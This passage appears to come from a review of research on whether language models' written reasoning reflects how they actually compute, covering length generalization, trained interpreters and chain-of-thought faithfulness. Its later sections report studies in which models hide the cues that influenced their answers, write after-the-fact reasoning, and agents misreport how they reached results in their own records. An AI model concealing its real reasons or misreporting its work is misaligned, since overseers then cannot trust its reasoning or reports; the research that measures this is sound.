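Only Block World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks, usefully tests longer inputs, because the models had already failed the other three puzzles at the training sizes. The 11.1% for the Tower of Hanoi came from solving one instance out of nine, which had a single disk, and the models solved Checker Jumping only when the starting position was already the goal.

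The best Block World model, T5-small (60 million parameters), solved 84% of puzzles at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10. Mannem and colleagues consider this gradual decline a sign that it had learned a general rule. They think Block World was easier because its solutions are short and the model needs to check only the top of a stack to see whether a block can move.

The decline is still steeper than a constant error rate would produce. The smaller puzzles take about six moves on average and the larger ones about nine. At a constant error rate per move, the p<sup>n</sup> formula would predict about 96% on the larger puzzles, so the error rate per move must have risen roughly fivefold. The model may have learned a rule that works less well with more blocks. The test also measures planning, because the model has to choose each move itself.

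### How long must the training examples be?

In theory, very short examples can be enough. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, consider machines that read a list one item at a time and move between a fixed number of states. If the correct machine has c states, a learner that always chooses the simplest machine consistent with the examples needs to see only the inputs up to length

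2c − 2

Parity needs two states, so the seven lists of up to two bits, including the empty one, would be enough to identify the rule. LaMDA trained on much longer lists that also contained enough information, but it still failed because its training favored a different solution.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied an idealized type of transformer whose attention becomes more precise as inputs get longer. They proved that, with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a training length that guarantees success at every greater length, even when there is a known limit on the size of the program to be learned. Two programs can agree on all inputs up to some enormous length and then disagree. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient training length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially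 with the size of the program.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also studies fixed precision, in networks without position encodings. It calculates a length C, which depends on the sizes of two networks, such that if the two agree on every input up to length C, they agree on all inputs. But real training uses only a sample of inputs, and a random input of length C may be very unlikely to reveal a difference. Training on much longer examples can greatly reduce the number needed. With two possible symbols and C=30, guaranteeing success takes about a billion times as many examples of length 30 as it does of much longer ones.

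Yang and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which models trained on 15-digit sums couldn't add 20-digit numbers, but models trained on 30-digit sums generalized to 60 digits. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that small transformers generalize to longer inputs when shorter training inputs can reproduce the network's internal behavior on the longer ones. The sorting results fit this idea, because a network trained on random lists of 16 numbers gets little practice with the crowded stretches that fill a list of 200.

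### Length tests and the four claims

A length test gives direct evidence for claim (1), that the written steps are correct, if researchers check the whole trace as well as the answer. That evidence covers only the lengths they test, and Yang and colleagues' proof means there may be no way to calculate how long the test inputs would have to be to show that the steps are correct at every length.

Success on longer inputs with a written trace supports claim (2), that the answer depends on the steps, only if the model fails at that length when it writes no steps or writes dots in their place. Failure on longer inputs is weak evidence against claim (2), because even a model that relies completely on its trace will go wrong when it miscopies a digit.

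Success on long inputs gives some support to claim (3), that each state comes from the previous one by the step rule, especially if accuracy per step stays constant. A model that worked everything out again from the question would have more to do at each successive step, so its later steps should be less accurate. But a capable model might be able to do this without losing accuracy, as the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' test may have done when they kept a running total. Changing a written carry in a sum longer than any in training would test the claim more directly.

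A length test is least useful for testing claim (4). Success on longer lists didn't show how the sorting networks worked, so researchers had to remove a layer to tell the two solutions apart. When longer problems contain new kinds of steps, failure on them can show that a model uses an approximate method. But short sums already contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so even a perfect result on thousand-digit sums would not show how the model adds 8 and 7.

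## Can a model run any procedure it is given?

Most of the models described so far ran one procedure, or a few, that they had learned in training or from the prompt. An *interpreter* is a program that takes another program as part of its input and carries out that program's instructions. A language model that worked as an interpreter would allow the strictest test of whether the stated procedure is the one that runs, because anyone could change a line of the program and check whether the trace changed to match. A model that relied on a memorized way of adding, for example, would give wrong answers when the program defined addition differently.

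In an early attempt, Nye and colleagues' models traced short Python programs. Researchers have since worked out in theory what an interpreter needs, and have trained several small ones.

### Why one forward pass is not enough

The fixed number of layers in a network limits what it can compute in a single forward pass. In running parity, for example, each state records whether the list so far has an odd number of 1s. Each state depends on the one before it, so a 12-layer network that applied the rule once per layer would run out of layers after 12 bits.

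Parity does have the shortcut of counting the 1s, which an attention head can do by averaging the whole list at once. The average of a 1,000-bit list is 0.5 if it contains 500 ones and 0.501 if it contains 501. This difference shrinks as the list gets longer, and a network stores its numbers with limited precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can't compute parity in one pass for lists of every length. The limit disappears if precision can grow slowly with the length of the list, and in their experiments one layer was enough for parity.

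Rearranging five objects has no known shortcut of this kind. Each item on the list is a new rearrangement, and the order matters, so counting doesn't help. Li and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about parallel circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this task in one pass at every length, even with slowly growing precision. In their experiments, networks that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five numbers. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each step did well.

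Li and colleagues tested whether the second group did better only because its training examples contained more information, a possibility Nye and colleagues had raised about scratchpads. They trained other networks to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back, and those networks also did poorly on the task. For this task, then, the benefit came from using the steps while solving the problem.

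### What written steps make possible

Writing down each state removes the limit because the next forward pass can start from that state and use all its layers. For a list of 1,000 bits, the network writes 1,000 states, and each pass only has to combine the previous state with the next bit.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that every procedure with a fixed number of possible states (parity has two) can be run by a transformer that writes one state per item. The transformer fetches and combines its inputs much as Cabannes and colleagues' trained networks do with their iteration heads.

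A second theorem extends the result to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, rather than the whole tape. To read a cell, attention adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then finds the last symbol written there. This is one of the two operations that Kraus and colleagues identified as limits on written traces, so the proof relies on an operation that is hard for trained networks.

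Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits built from simple logic gates, with one written token for each gate. All three theorems have conditions:

| Theorem | What some transformer can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, fixed number of states | Run the procedure on n items by writing n states and then an answer | Each head divides its attention equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. Precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The network uses a slightly modified way of rescaling its activations. |
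| Merrill and Sabharwal, Turing machines | Reproduce t steps of the machine with t written tokens, plus the output | The same, and no token can attend to itself. The number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. |
| Li and colleagues, circuits | Reproduce a circuit of T gates with about T written tokens | Precision is fixed, but the number of activations per token grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Each input length can have its own network, and T grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. |

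The circuit theorem allows a different network for each input length, so it can't explain how one model handles longer inputs. More generally, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't mean training will find them.

### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer, with weights set by hand, that runs programs placed in its input when its output is fed back in as the next input. One version uses SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction specifies two memory cells, a and b, and a line of the program, c. The computer subtracts the number in a from the number in b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to line c. Otherwise, it goes to the next line. Any program can be written with this instruction, given enough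 memory.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a member of that team, later asked in *Can You Train a Computer?* whether training could find such weights. A network with 4.9 million parameters was trained only on single steps. It received the contents of a machine with 32 memory cells and learned to output the contents after one instruction. It then ran whole programs that it had never seen in full, including division and square roots, and got over 99.5% of about 800 runs right. The longest correct run took 61 steps.

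Nearly all its errors were failures to copy one of the roughly 30 cells that should have stayed the same, much as Codex's errors in addition came mostly from copying digits. The experiment also shows how accuracy measured token by token can mislead. Only two of the 33 values change at each step, so a network that copied its input unaltered would score about 94% without executing anything.

### Training on random programs

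In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter for a richer language called MicroPy. It has conditions, functions that can call themselves, and objects whose properties a program can change. It has no built-in arithmetic, so a program for addition has to work on strings of bits.

At each step, the model's prompt contains the program's definitions, the current values and a *stack*, which is a list of unfinished tasks with the newest last. The model writes what should replace the newest task. Every step is either a *retrieval*, which looks something up in the prompt, or a *rewrite*, which simplifies an expression.

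One test program flips bits with a function not(p), defined as "if p, then false, otherwise true". Suppose that p is true. Without some of the bookkeeping, two of the steps are:

| Step | End of the stack | What the model does | What replaces the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Look up p | Finds the latest value of p among the current variables | true |
| Rewrite | If true, then false, otherwise true | Chooses the first option because the condition is true | false |

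The model has 59.5 million parameters. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 500 billion tokens from random programs that served no purpose. The traces had at most 128 lines. A second generator produced unusual stacks, so that training also covered steps that random programs rarely contain.

They tested it on 252 cases of six tasks, using human-written programs. The programs copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked or searched for solutions to small logic problems. The longest trace, for a multiplication, had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit. Token-level accuracy was 100% on every task.

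### Deleting finished work

A trace of 7,552 lines would not fit in the model's 4,096-token window. MicroPy therefore uses a method from *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025). The model writes one marker when it starts a subtask, another before the result and a third after it. When the third marker appears, ordinary software deletes the markers and the intermediate steps and keeps the result. For example, only "false" remains of the call to not(p).

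With deletion, the length of the text depends on how much the program has to remember at once, rather than on how long it has been running. In one kind of logic problem with ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. Yang, Srebro and colleagues also prove that, for any Turing machine, some transformer with this deletion rule can reproduce the machine's run using text roughly as long as the part of the tape the machine uses. The total number of tokens written stays proportional to the number of steps because the transformer summarizes its state only when the text grows to more than twice the length of that state. Summarizing after every token would take far too long.

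In MicroPy's tests, the full traces were much longer than any in training, but no prompt was longer than 2,197 tokens. The results are therefore evidence that the model can apply its rules thousands of times, but they don't measure length generalization in the usual sense of handling longer contexts.

### What the 100% measures

Xu and colleagues tested each step separately. They turned the test traces into about 225,000 prompts, each containing the correct state at that point in the trace, and scored the model on how many tokens of the next step it got right. They don't report a success rate for complete runs in which each prompt depends on the model's earlier output.

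Testing each step separately would normally leave a serious gap, because a model that got 99.99% of steps right would have only a 47% chance of completing 7,552 of them without an error. But if the score is exactly 100%, complete runs must also succeed, because the model always writes its most likely token and the software always deletes in the same way. If the first step is right, the second prompt is identical to the one in the test, so the second step is right too, and so on to the end.

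Rounding could invalidate this argument. A version of the model trained on less varied data failed on one program because it got seven tokens wrong in 3,544 steps. Since most steps contain several tokens, the model's token-level accuracy on that program must have been well above 99.8%.

That version's training data contained no functions without arguments, and all seven errors occurred around calls to such functions. In another program, it had to copy a list of 52 changes, longer than any such list in training, and wrote the wrong object's name in the 18th. The final model's training data covered both situations, and it handled them correctly. "Universal" describes what a programmer can write in MicroPy, but the model itself can run a new program only if the program fits in its window and the steps look like those it practiced. All the results come from a single training run.

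### Does the model or the system run the program?

Software around a network can carry out most of a procedure, leaving the network little to do. Before succeeding with SUBLEQ, Papailiopoulos asked the coding agent Codex to build a transformer that ran the language. Its system passed the tests, but ordinary code fetched each instruction and the numbers it needed and decided whether to jump, which is most of what an interpreter does.

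MicroPy's software only calls the model, applies the deletion rule and passes on the shortened text. The rule is the same for every program and contains nothing about conditions or variables. The model has to find the newest task, look up the right definition or value and write the result. In Meyerson and colleagues' million-step run, software also supplied the position of the disks in a fixed format and took votes to correct errors.

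It seems fair to say that the model carries out each instruction and the combined system runs the program. Without the software, the longer traces would overflow the context window. Like Meyerson and colleagues' run, this arrangement strongly supports claim (3), that the step rule produces each state from the previous one.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a more extreme division of labor between model and software. Its system of 1,857 rules can, with enough memory, reproduce any computation. Each rule uses the two symbols at the front of a string to determine which one or two symbols to add at the end. Software then moves one symbol along the string. With a prompt found by automated trial and error, a Llama 4 model applied every rule correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*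 (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) had already reported the same result for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2,027 rules.

Since there are only 1,857 cases and the model's output doesn't vary, testing each rule once covers every step of every possible run, as with Mohsenvand's worksheet. MicroPy allows far too many prompts to test this way.

Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from networks with random weights, after training a code that translated the symbols into inputs and the outputs back into symbols. They conclude that the ability to compute anything is present before training. But random weights contain no information about the 1,857 rules, so that information must have come from the trained code. It makes little sense here to credit the network alone with running the program.

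### Writing the whole trace

*An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (Sun, 2025) reports much less encouraging results with a simpler language. Programs in this language can add or subtract 1, test whether two values are equal, repeat a block of lines, and add or remove items from a list. The models, with about 154 million parameters, had to write the entire trace without deleting anything, and a trace counted as correct only if every step was right.

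Training programs had 5 to 40 lines, traces of 5 to 103 steps and lists of 5 to 10 numbers. Sun then increased one of these at a time, while keeping all the text within the 4,096 tokens used in training. The networks differed in how they kept track of position:

| Position method | Familiar sizes | Lists of 10–15 | Programs of 41–60 lines | Traces of 172–300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, a common method that encodes position as a rotation | 92.6% | 65.5% | 40.8% | 3.9% |
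| No explicit position signal | 99.0% | 90.3% | 46.5% | 14.2% |
| ALiBi, which favors recent tokens | 96.8% | 86.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| NaPE, in which only half the heads favor recent tokens | 98.3% | 93.4% | 57.4% | 93.5% |

The first column covers programs of 21 to 40 lines with traces of 90 to 103 steps. If the error rate per step had stayed the same on the longer traces, the p<sup>n</sup> formula would predict about 83% for RoPE and 96% for NaPE. NaPE came close to its prediction, so its errors look like occasional slips. RoPE fell far below its prediction, which suggests the network lost its place as the trace grew. To write a step, a network needs both the latest value of a variable, which is often nearby, and a line of the program, which may be far back. NaPE may do well because different heads can specialize in the two searches.

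No method solved the problem of longer programs. The best result was 64.8%, from a network that had no position signal but mixed information between neighboring tokens. It scored only 58.0% on longer lists. Unfamiliar line numbers can't explain the failures, since Sun varied the line numbers in training to prevent that problem. Longer programs tend to have more branches, which gives a network more chances to make an error.

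### Why the two results differ

MicroPy's model was less than half the size of Sun's, and it used RoPE, which did badly in Sun's tests. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Sun | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text in front of the model | The program and the whole trace so far | The program and the current state |
| Longest trace in training | 103 steps | 128 lines |
| Longest trace in testing | 300 steps | 7,552 lines |
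| Training tokens | About 10 billion | About 500 billion |
| Choice of training examples | Random programs, balanced by length | Random programs, plus examples built to cover unusual steps |
| What counts as correct | The whole trace | Each token, given the correct text before it |

The scoring probably matters least, since a score of exactly 100% on single steps would also mean 100% on whole traces. Deletion is the most likely reason for the difference on long traces. Sun's models had to distinguish a variable's latest value from all its earlier ones, while MicroPy's prompt holds only what the program still needs. But MicroPy's model also trained on about 50 times as much text, with examples chosen to cover difficult steps. The MicroPy experiments also used fairly short test programs and had no equivalent of Sun's hardest test, which used programs longer than any in training.

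Training MicroPy's model with and without deletion would separate these causes. Xu and colleagues compared the length of the text in the two cases but not the accuracy. Yang, Srebro and colleagues compared accuracy on a puzzle in which a solver works out from clues who lives in each of five houses. A network with 25 million parameters solved 97% of the puzzles with deletion, while the same design solved 25% without it. However, the full working could run to about 151,000 tokens, and the network could read only 2,048, so it could not use all its steps. When the researchers removed that limit on smaller logic problems, the network with deletion still needed less computation to learn.

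Even with deletion, only 78% of the network's steps on the five-house puzzle matched those of the algorithm that produced the training traces. A correct answer therefore did not guarantee that the network had followed that algorithm exactly.

### Keeping the data outside

A system can also reduce how much the model has to remember by storing data in an external memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* tested this mainly with Mamba, a network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of attending to the whole text. Without external memory, such a model must eventually fail at tasks whose answers keep getting longer, because its memory has a limited number of possible states and it can therefore produce only a limited number of different answers.

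In the experiments, the model could place pointers on an external record of the text, move them one token left or right, and read the token they pointed to. For long addition, it read one digit of each number, wrote the result and moved on. After training on sums of up to 5 digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The researchers counted a sum as correct only if the answer was right and every step matched the algorithm. On the Tower of Hanoi, Mamba generalized from 8 disks in training to 12, with 49% accuracy in the best of ten training runs.

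*To Infinity and Beyond* also proves that a model with a fixed memory and repeated access to such a tool can learn any computable task from suitable traces. This result is about learning, unlike the theorems about transformers, but the learner in the proof matches its input against stored examples instead of adjusting weights as a neural network does. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines external memory with PENCIL's deletion rule, which removes old working while the data stays available.

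By contrast, transformers trained with the same tool and the same kind of traces failed to extend addition far beyond the training lengths. After training on multiplying numbers of up to 10 digits by a single digit, the best transformer scored 79% on 20-digit numbers, while Mamba scored 100% on 1,000-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer can still attend to all its old commands, which may be part of the problem. But a transformer that could attend only a fixed distance back also failed, so the growing text probably isn't the only cause.

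## Does this hold for procedures the model states itself?

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the procedure and the model only had to follow it. In ordinary use, a chatbot chooses its own method, and any description of that method also comes from the model. What its text can show about the computation depends on whether there is a fixed procedure to compare the steps with, and on whether the text came before the answer:

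| Case | What happens | What the text is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied procedure | A person gives the rules, and the model writes out the steps before it answers. | Whether the model followed the rules, since a program can check each line. Changing a line tests whether the answer depends on it. |
| Self-stated procedure | The model describes a method, writes out each step and then answers. | The description shows that the model can explain the method. The steps show whether it kept to its own description, and researchers can change them in the same way. |
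| Free reasoning | The model writes reasoning of any kind and then answers. | Some of what may have influenced the answer. Without a stated rule, the text can't show that the model ran a particular procedure. |
| Later explanation | The model answers directly and explains afterward. | Only that the model can describe a method, because it had already given the answer. |

After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had carried the 1. An explanation given afterward can still describe the method correctly, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

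A model given a procedure may not use it. *AlgBench* (2026), a test of how well reasoning models understand algorithms, has a separate class of errors for replies that abandon the requested algorithm. These replies try every possibility in turn, go straight to a formula, refuse to write out the steps, or guess. They count as errors even if the substitute method is sound. A reader can spot the switch because the prompt names the algorithm to use, whereas the same switch in free reasoning wouldn't break any stated rule.

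### Explaining a rule and breaking it

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that language models can explain rules that they can't reliably apply. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11−9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. GPT-4o also called 9.11 larger and brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used the same two numbers as its example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

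Zhang proposes three causes, all of which come from the design of language models and the way developers train them:

1. Each token starts out as a single list of numbers, its *embedding*, which has to serve every context the token appears in. The text "9.11" can be a date, a software version or a decimal. LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older open model, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".
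2. Attention can only mix information that is already in the text, so the MLP layers have to produce any new value, such as 3354 for 43×78. The type of MLP that Zhang considers can't multiply exactly, so training makes it store patterns that link questions to answers.
3. Training treats an explanation of multiplication and a worked multiplication as two pieces of text to predict. Nothing in this process makes the model use the first to carry out the second.

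The MLP's output consists of linear pieces, and none of them can match the product xy throughout its region. Each piece has the form ax+by+c, so adding 1 to x changes the piece by a, whatever the value of y, but changes the product by y.

For the third cause, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, a calculation in symbols, and a sentence containing the result. In LLaMA2-7B-chat's representations, the instructions clustered well apart from the other two forms. Zhang concludes that knowledge of how to explain a procedure and the ability to execute it lie in separate regions of the model, and expects the problem to persist in larger models unless their design changes.

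None of the three causes is strong enough to support this conclusion. An embedding is only a starting point, which later layers adjust to the context. For example, the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found represent numbers in an orderly way. Claude also compared the numbers correctly in its own example, despite the mixed meanings of "9.11".

The proof about multiplication covers exact results over an unlimited range of numbers. But to write a digit correctly, a model only has to make the right token more likely than the others, and one step of long addition has few possible inputs. Models can also learn to compute products they couldn't have memorized. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers, which form about 8×10<sup>17</sup> pairs.

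The clusters are weak evidence too, because instructions and calculations differ in wording and would probably form separate groups anyway. Even if the groups are far apart, a model may still be able to use one kind of text to produce the other. Codex's reliance on the worked steps in Zhou and colleagues' prompt suggests that models can do this. A weaker form of the third cause is plausible, namely that training doesn't force a model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues also propose this for Haiku.

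### Does writing out the steps help?

Claude's two answers about 9.11 suggest that writing out the comparison made the difference, although the questions also differed. Zhang tested this more carefully on multiplication. Three models first had to answer directly, then received prompts that broke each problem into steps by place value. They couldn't use tools or correct themselves. These are the shares of correct answers:

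| Problem | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 5-digit numbers, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Two 5-digit numbers, steps supplied | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Two 10-digit numbers, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two 10-digit numbers, steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With five-digit numbers, the written steps eliminated nearly all failures in two of the three models. With ten-digit numbers, every answer was wrong, even though Gemini and Claude got 95–100% of the individual steps right. All 20 of Gemini's failures and all 20 of Claude's came from the final addition, as did 18 of GPT-4o's 21.

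Zhang takes this as evidence that models can't execute a procedure reliably even with perfect instructions. The position of the errors suggests, more narrowly, that the final addition was too hard for these models. Kasliwal's small network failed at the same point. Breaking the addition into smaller steps might have helped, though Zhang objects that extra steps create new places for errors.

The best newer models in Mohsenvand's test multiplied 20-digit numbers without a mistake, so the ten-digit failures don't reflect a permanent limit on models that can write out their work.

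Zhang supplied the steps in the main experiment. In a separate part, the models wrote their own instructions for breaking up the multiplication. All three succeeded with five-digit numbers. With ten-digit numbers, Claude's and Gemini's breakdowns were still perfect, while 65% of GPT-4o's steps were right. Zhang scored these instructions without having the models carry them out, so the results don't show how often a model follows its own plan. Claude and Gemini would probably have done about as well with their own plans, since these were as accurate as the supplied ones.

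Written steps also seem to help outside arithmetic. In one puzzle, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. Leading models of 2024 often got this wrong, but Zhang notes that reasoning models can solve it.

Zhang still considers written steps a workaround, because the model has to recognize when it needs them. A model that immediately gives the wrong answer "9.11" has shown no sign of recognizing that it needs the rule for decimals. This objection doesn't apply when a developer requires the steps every time, because the model doesn't have to choose when to reason.

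### Stating a method and then acting on it

Few experiments compare the method a model states with the steps it then takes. One that comes close is *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which had Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, write out an algorithm and then act on it. The model has to choose repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. The algorithm, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each option a score:

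score = average reward so far + a bonus that is larger for options the model has tried less often

Gemma2 wrote out the algorithm, counted how often it had tried each option, and calculated the averages and scores. It should then choose the option with the highest score. The correct option had the highest score in 89% of its written calculations. The paper calls it a *knowing–doing gap* when a model makes this calculation correctly but chooses a different option.

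*PaperGuide* (2026), a study of small models that read research papers, used a version of this test with three options and the scores defined in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B identified the best option on 13.7% of the steps, and on those steps it chose that option 41.6% of the time. Picking at random would give about 33%. After training to read papers more efficiently, the same kind of model followed its correct calculations 50.3% of the time.

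For these small models, claim (2), that the answer depends on the written steps, seems to fail in many cases. The failure occurs at the simplest step, where the model only has to pick the option it has just identified, so checking only the written calculation would have missed it. However, correct calculations were so rare that the steps where they occurred may not be typical.

A model can also correctly state a simple fact about its next move and then act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open reasoning models, as it moved around a grid. The paper describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

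When an agent works by issuing commands, researchers can also compare its later account with a log. The agents in *ASPIRE* (2026) fit mathematical models to measured data and keep a record of how they did it. The researchers checked 30 records by hand and found no undisclosed mismatch between the parameter types in the records and those in the scripts the agents had run. But nine records misreported where the structure of the mathematical model had come from, and some of these credited an analysis the agent had run only after choosing the structure. The records were more reliable about methods and results than about the reasons for them.

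A fuller test would have a model describe its method and then solve new problems step by step. A program would compare each step with the description. For 29+57, the description might start with the tens, as in the GASING method. If the trace starts with 9+7 and a carried 1, it doesn't follow the stated method, even though both methods give 86. Researchers could also edit the description and see whether the steps change to match.

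### Free reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines free reasoning on a puzzle with a well-known algorithm. It gave a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi to gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length. (The models whose accuracy collapsed in Shojaee and colleagues' tests were older, and the tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

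The researchers found six main patterns in the reasoning, including looking for an analogy, working out a strategy much as a person might, and searching systematically through possible moves. High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't mean the models ran the textbook algorithm, or any single procedure.

To find out whether the text influenced the answer, the researchers focused on the parts where a model worked out a strategy and checked its own work. They corrected some checks the model had got wrong and introduced errors into others it had got right. Both changes affected how often the final solution was correct.

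This is good evidence for claim (2), because the outcome changed when the researchers changed the content of the text. It is weaker evidence for claim (3), that each state comes from the previous one by the step rule, because the models switched between approaches and had no single step rule to follow.

The study also looked for what makes the model check its work. The gpt-oss models contain many alternative MLP blocks, called *experts*, and use only a few of them for each token. A small set of experts strongly affected whether the model checked its work, and the researchers could make it start checking by combining their outputs.

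### Answers settled before the reasoning

On other tasks, a model's answer seems to be set before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they tested whether a probe could predict the final answer from the activations at that colon.

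In the table, a probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how much one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, gained from writing out its reasoning:

| Task | Probe scores across the five models | Gemma 2 9B, no reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
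| Judging sentences about sports | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the reasoning helped most. On that task, the models probably work out much of the answer as they write.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as Shalev Merin's experiments showed. Cox and colleagues therefore added the direction found by the probe to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. Some of the altered models wrote false statements that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

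Cox and colleagues altered the activations at every token, including those of the final answer, so they acknowledge that part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. In a reasoning model, the same intervention rarely changed the answer.

A model can settle on an answer early and still change it to match the written reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the other answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models could answer those questions without the reasoning.

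Larger reasoning models show a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b developed. They used probes and also cut the reasoning short at different points to make the model answer. A separate model read the text so far and reported whether the text indicated an answer.

On multiple-choice questions that mostly required recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three measures started near chance and rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probes improved and how fast the reader did. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference fell from 0.417 on the recall questions to 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell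 only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the model's text still only partly reflected its progress on the harder questions.

A model can also settle on its answer before it finishes writing. According to *The termination circuit*, the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B usually does so about halfway through its text on the GSM8K problems it solves. The first half could then contribute to the answer even if the rest does not.

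A model's training also matters. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on questions that mostly involved common sense and analysis. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning changed their answers in 65% of cases. Ordinary chat models did so in 25%, and models trained to reason through reinforcement learning in 24%.

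An unchanged answer doesn't prove the reasoning did nothing, since a model might consider an alternative and then reject it. The researchers checked for this by measuring each model's confidence in its final answer after each step. In most of the chat models, the confidence hardly moved. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it moved noticeably even when the answer stayed the same. In the models trained by imitation, it often jumped at the last step, which suggests they needed most of the text to reach their answers.

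### What necessary text can leave out

These results support the view that written reasoning reveals something about how a model solved a problem if the model couldn't have solved it without writing. In that case, the text has to contain information that the solution needs. Kudo and colleagues' patching experiments, in which each written value depended on an earlier one, fit this view. It also explains why written reasoning is a poor guide on easy questions, which the model can answer without it.

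The opposing view is that even text the model needs can omit what influenced it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by adding misleading cues to questions. One cue said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular option, which the researchers had picked at random. Another put that option in a block of data above the question, labeled as the answer. When the model switched to the suggested option, they checked whether its reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

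Lewis-Lim and colleagues expected that a model influenced by an unmentioned cue would favor the suggested answer from the beginning. In two smaller models trained by imitation, the probability of that answer often rose only as the model wrote its reasoning, so the text was leading the model toward the answer without mentioning the cue. In the reasoning models, the probability was high from the start even when the text credited the cue. The researchers conclude that text can influence an answer or explain it honestly without doing both.

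Models often seem to be influenced by things they don't mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested for this with hints. According to Cox and colleagues' summary, models acknowledged using a hint in less than 20% of cases, and were more likely to acknowledge a direct suggestion than an answer hidden in data.

An early answer is not always a sign of such an omission. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models most often gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they strongly favored that answer from the start. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their initial preference was weak.

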